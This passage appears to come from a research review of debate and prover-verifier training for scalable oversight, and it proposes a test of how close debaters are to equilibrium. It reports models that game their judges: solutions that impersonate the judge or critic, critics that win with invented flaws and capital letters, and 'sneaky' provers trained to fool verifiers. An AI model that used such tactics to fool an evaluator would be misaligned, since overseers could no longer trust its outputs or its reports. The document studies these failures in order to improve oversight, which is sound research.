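The setup also departed from the theory. Bob learned from the larger models' labels and was penalized by the squared error of his probability, so the game was not zero-sum. The paper doesn't describe any bets whose stakes grow with depth. Nothing made Alice's subclaims imply the main claim, and they often drifted away from it, so her arguments were not stable. Guan and Hou did follow the theory's advice to update Bob several times for each update to Alice.

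Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient training, and say that scale alone does not explain the failure. The experiment can't really establish that. Bob failed at what was ordinary supervised learning against an opponent who hardly changed, so something went wrong before strategic play could matter. Weak models, noisy labels and too little training are all plausible causes. The reading task is a less likely cause, because other researchers had already trained an 8-billion-parameter model to debate on the same dataset. Guan and Hou plan to make the labels reliable first, then train Bob alone until his probabilities are accurate, and only later train both players together, which would help to separate the causes.

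### Debaters that learned to win

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the earlier success. One debater defended the correct answer to a question about a story, and the other defended the most tempting wrong answer. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. The debaters, based on Llama 3, were first trained to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debates. Two rounds of self-play training followed, each adding about 7,500 pairs of speeches scored by the judge's confidence.

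After training, the model beat its starting version in 82.5% of matchups, and the judge's accuracy on 433 test questions was 4 percentage points higher. Training a lone "consultant" to persuade the same judge brought no such improvement. The debaters also quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, and the versions that did well with this judge also did well with GPT-4o, so they had apparently learned something more useful than one judge's quirks.

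Neither the win rate nor the judge's accuracy shows how close the debaters were to an equilibrium. Each matchup covered both sides of a question, so the value of the game was a 50% chance of winning. The trained model's 82.5% win rate against the starting model therefore shows that the starting model's exploitability was at least 32.5 percentage points. It gives no upper bound on the trained model's exploitability, since a new opponent might beat that model just as badly. Judge accuracy depends on which two debaters the judge hears, so it can rise even if some lie that neither has tried would fool the judge every time.

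Another reason for doubt is that these debaters had not yet shown the skill in refutation on which an honest equilibrium depends. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading two speakers who never saw each other's arguments, and debates with one turn worked as well as debates with two. Either the debaters weren't refuting each other effectively or the judge took little notice of their refutations.

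### The clearest success so far

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a much stronger model. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both Alice, who solves a competition-style math problem, and Bob, who writes a short critique. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stays frozen and can solve about 67% of the problems itself. It votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes she wins, and Bob gets the rest. The correct answers play no part in the reward, so the researchers could use them to see when Alice was fooling the judge.

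Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% when she trained with Bob, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. The two-point gain from debate is modest evidence, since it rests on four runs with Bob and three without. It is more persuasive that her accuracy then stayed near its peak with Bob, while without him it fell as her reward kept rising. By 60% of the way through training without Bob, nearly all her solutions contained text impersonating the judge or Bob.

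This success depended on limiting Bob's critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, he won on almost every problem by writing at length, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton add in a blog post with the same title that accuracy collapsed. Even with the limit, Bob used bold type and capitals and announced catastrophic flaws. Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate a Bob who lies, because developers would keep only Alice's first answer. But the word limit changes the game. Without it, better play by Bob made Alice worse, so getting closer to equilibrium would probably have done harm.

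Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment on easier math problems, in which Alice's accuracy rose but Bob learned to win with spurious critiques. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls preventing such exploitation of the judge an open challenge.

The DeepMind team also came closest to testing for convergence. They paired each saved version of Alice with versions of Bob from slightly earlier and slightly later in training, at intervals of 5% of the run. Bob improved for roughly the first 25% of training and Alice for the first 40%. After that, neither consistently beat the other's nearby versions, and there was no clear cycling. This is better evidence of convergence than a stable self-play win rate, which can occur while both players are still changing. But every opponent came from the same run, so Alice and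 Bob may have been missing the same arguments, and both may have stopped improving without reaching an equilibrium.

In another experiment, the researchers prompted Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and she reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. This is mildly reassuring about exploration hacking, but a prompted instruction is probably much easier to train away than a learned tendency.

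### Games with a fact-checker or a learning judge

A critic has less room to bluff when its reward doesn't depend on persuasion. In *RLAC* (2025), a generator writes a short biography, a critic picks one fact that is likely to be wrong, and a program checks it against Wikipedia. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the fact is wrong, and otherwise the generator does. With Qwen3-8B in both roles, the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies rose from 65% to 89%. A method that checks every fact reached 87% but needed almost six times as many checks.

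The same paper also trained the generator against a frozen critic. In a programming version of the game, the critic proposes a test that the generator's code might fail. Over three rounds of training, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%. The generator's score on a coding benchmark rose by only 0.6 points, so it seems mostly to have learned to avoid failing the kinds of tests that critic usually proposes. When the critic was trained too, the share stayed above 39%. Training against the frozen critic amounts to an exploitability test, but only of the critic as it was before training.

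In prover-verifier games, the judge is trained too. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a small verifier to recognize correct solutions, a "helpful" prover to convince it with correct ones and a "sneaky" prover to fool it with incorrect ones. The helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions but worse at checking the sneaky prover's. However, the helpful prover solved only about 60% of grade-school math problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct.

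*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoided this loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and training another, Llama-2-7b-chat, to rewrite the solution so that it is easier to check. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the originals and 22.3% for a prover trained in roughly the older way. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. They proved that in any Stackelberg equilibrium led by the verifier, the rewriter keeps the solver's answer and no false solution can fool the verifier.

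Their training procedure incidentally tests how close the verifier was to that equilibrium, because each round trains a new sneaky model from the original weights against the frozen verifier. In the second round, the sneaky model took longer to find convincing false solutions but still found them, so the verifier had become harder to exploit without reaching the equilibrium. The verifier learned from the sneaky models of all earlier rounds. This is similar to training against a pool of past opponents, which Irving and colleagues suggested as an imperfect way to avoid cycles.

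| Experiment | What the researchers measured | New opponent trained against a frozen player? |
|---|---|---|
| ***When Debate Fails*** | Estimator's accuracy, prover's reward | No |
| **Arnesen and colleagues** | Judge accuracy, win rate against other versions | No |
| **Kenton and colleagues** | Alice's accuracy, judge's reliability, win rates against nearby versions | No |
| ***RLAC*** | Correct facts, working code, errors found | Only against the untrained critic, which the generator learned to evade |
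| **Kim and Lee** | Accuracy, faithfulness to the solver's answer | Yes, against the verifier, which it still managed to fool |

### Experiments without training

Much of the other evidence on debate comes from players who did not train, so it cannot show whether training converges. The agents in the 2018 image debates, for example, chose their moves by search. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described debates between people, many of them about physics problems, in which dishonest debaters could build obfuscated arguments. The honest side knew these arguments contained a mistake but could not find it. None of the training experiments above measured whether models learn to produce such arguments. Guan and Hou wanted to study the problem, but their debates were shallow and they built no test with hidden flaws.

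Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, prompted models to debate code and logic puzzles. A critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of models. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections without checking them. These results are useful for choosing a judge and critic before training begins, but training may change how both players argue.

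The research group Arcadia Alignment used selection, which takes less compute, as a substitute for training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and the researchers calculated what would happen if each player chose its best option from a sample. On a set of programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reversed this effect. Choosing the strongest critiques instead of typical ones brought no significant further gain.

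That seems to conflict with *RLAC* and with preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which frozen critics did no better than no critic. The difference may be because selection works on each question separately, while training lets a generator learn which errors a frozen critic misses and exploit them across questions. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions in its main experiments and does not rule out a benefit from stronger critics.

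### A test that would measure convergence

To measure closeness to equilibrium, a developer has to give each player a serious chance to improve while the other stays fixed. For a debate like the one at DeepMind, the test could run as follows:

1. Save a separate copy of Alice and freeze it. If one network plays both roles, training Bob would otherwise change Alice too.
2. Train several new Bobs against her, with the same judge and word limit. One should continue from the latest Bob, one should start from the original model, and one should come from a different model family, which is less likely to share Alice's blind spots.
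3. Let some of them practice on earlier, weaker versions of Alice first. A similar progression turned failed attacks on AlphaZero into successful ones.
4. Track Alice's reward on new questions as the attackers train, and continue well beyond 2% of the compute used to train the debaters, in light of the attacks on KataGo.
5. Freeze Bob and do the same with new Alices.

The largest gain by any new Alice plus the largest gain by any new Bob is a lower bound on the players' combined exploitability. Buhl and colleagues define equilibrium over a model's policy for all debates, so each attacker should be a single network that does well on average across debates. Searching for a separate attack on every question would create a stronger opponent than the definition requires, though it might reveal weaknesses sooner.

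Prover-estimator debate needs a different fifth step because Alice leads. The relevant quantity is how much reward a new Alice would get after Bob has adapted to her, so Bob has to keep training while she changes.

If the attackers find nothing, they may be bad at attacking. The developer can check this by training a version of Alice with a known weakness, such as a false argument with a simple refutation, and seeing whether the same procedure finds it. If it doesn't, then finding nothing in the real Alice is only weak evidence that she has no such weakness.

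When an attack succeeds, the developer needs to know how. If the new Bob wins by finding real errors, training Alice against him should make her more accurate. He might instead win with capital letters and invented flaws. Either kind of win shows that the players are far from equilibrium, but in the second case moving closer to it could make Alice less accurate. Tests should therefore include questions with known answers, so that the developer can track her accuracy as well as her reward.

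The test also has limited precision. If Alice's reward has a standard deviation of 0.4 across debates, measuring her average to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 6,100 debates. That is precise enough to detect a large weakness, but one percentage point is 2,000 times the error that the prover-estimator theorem allowed in the earlier example.
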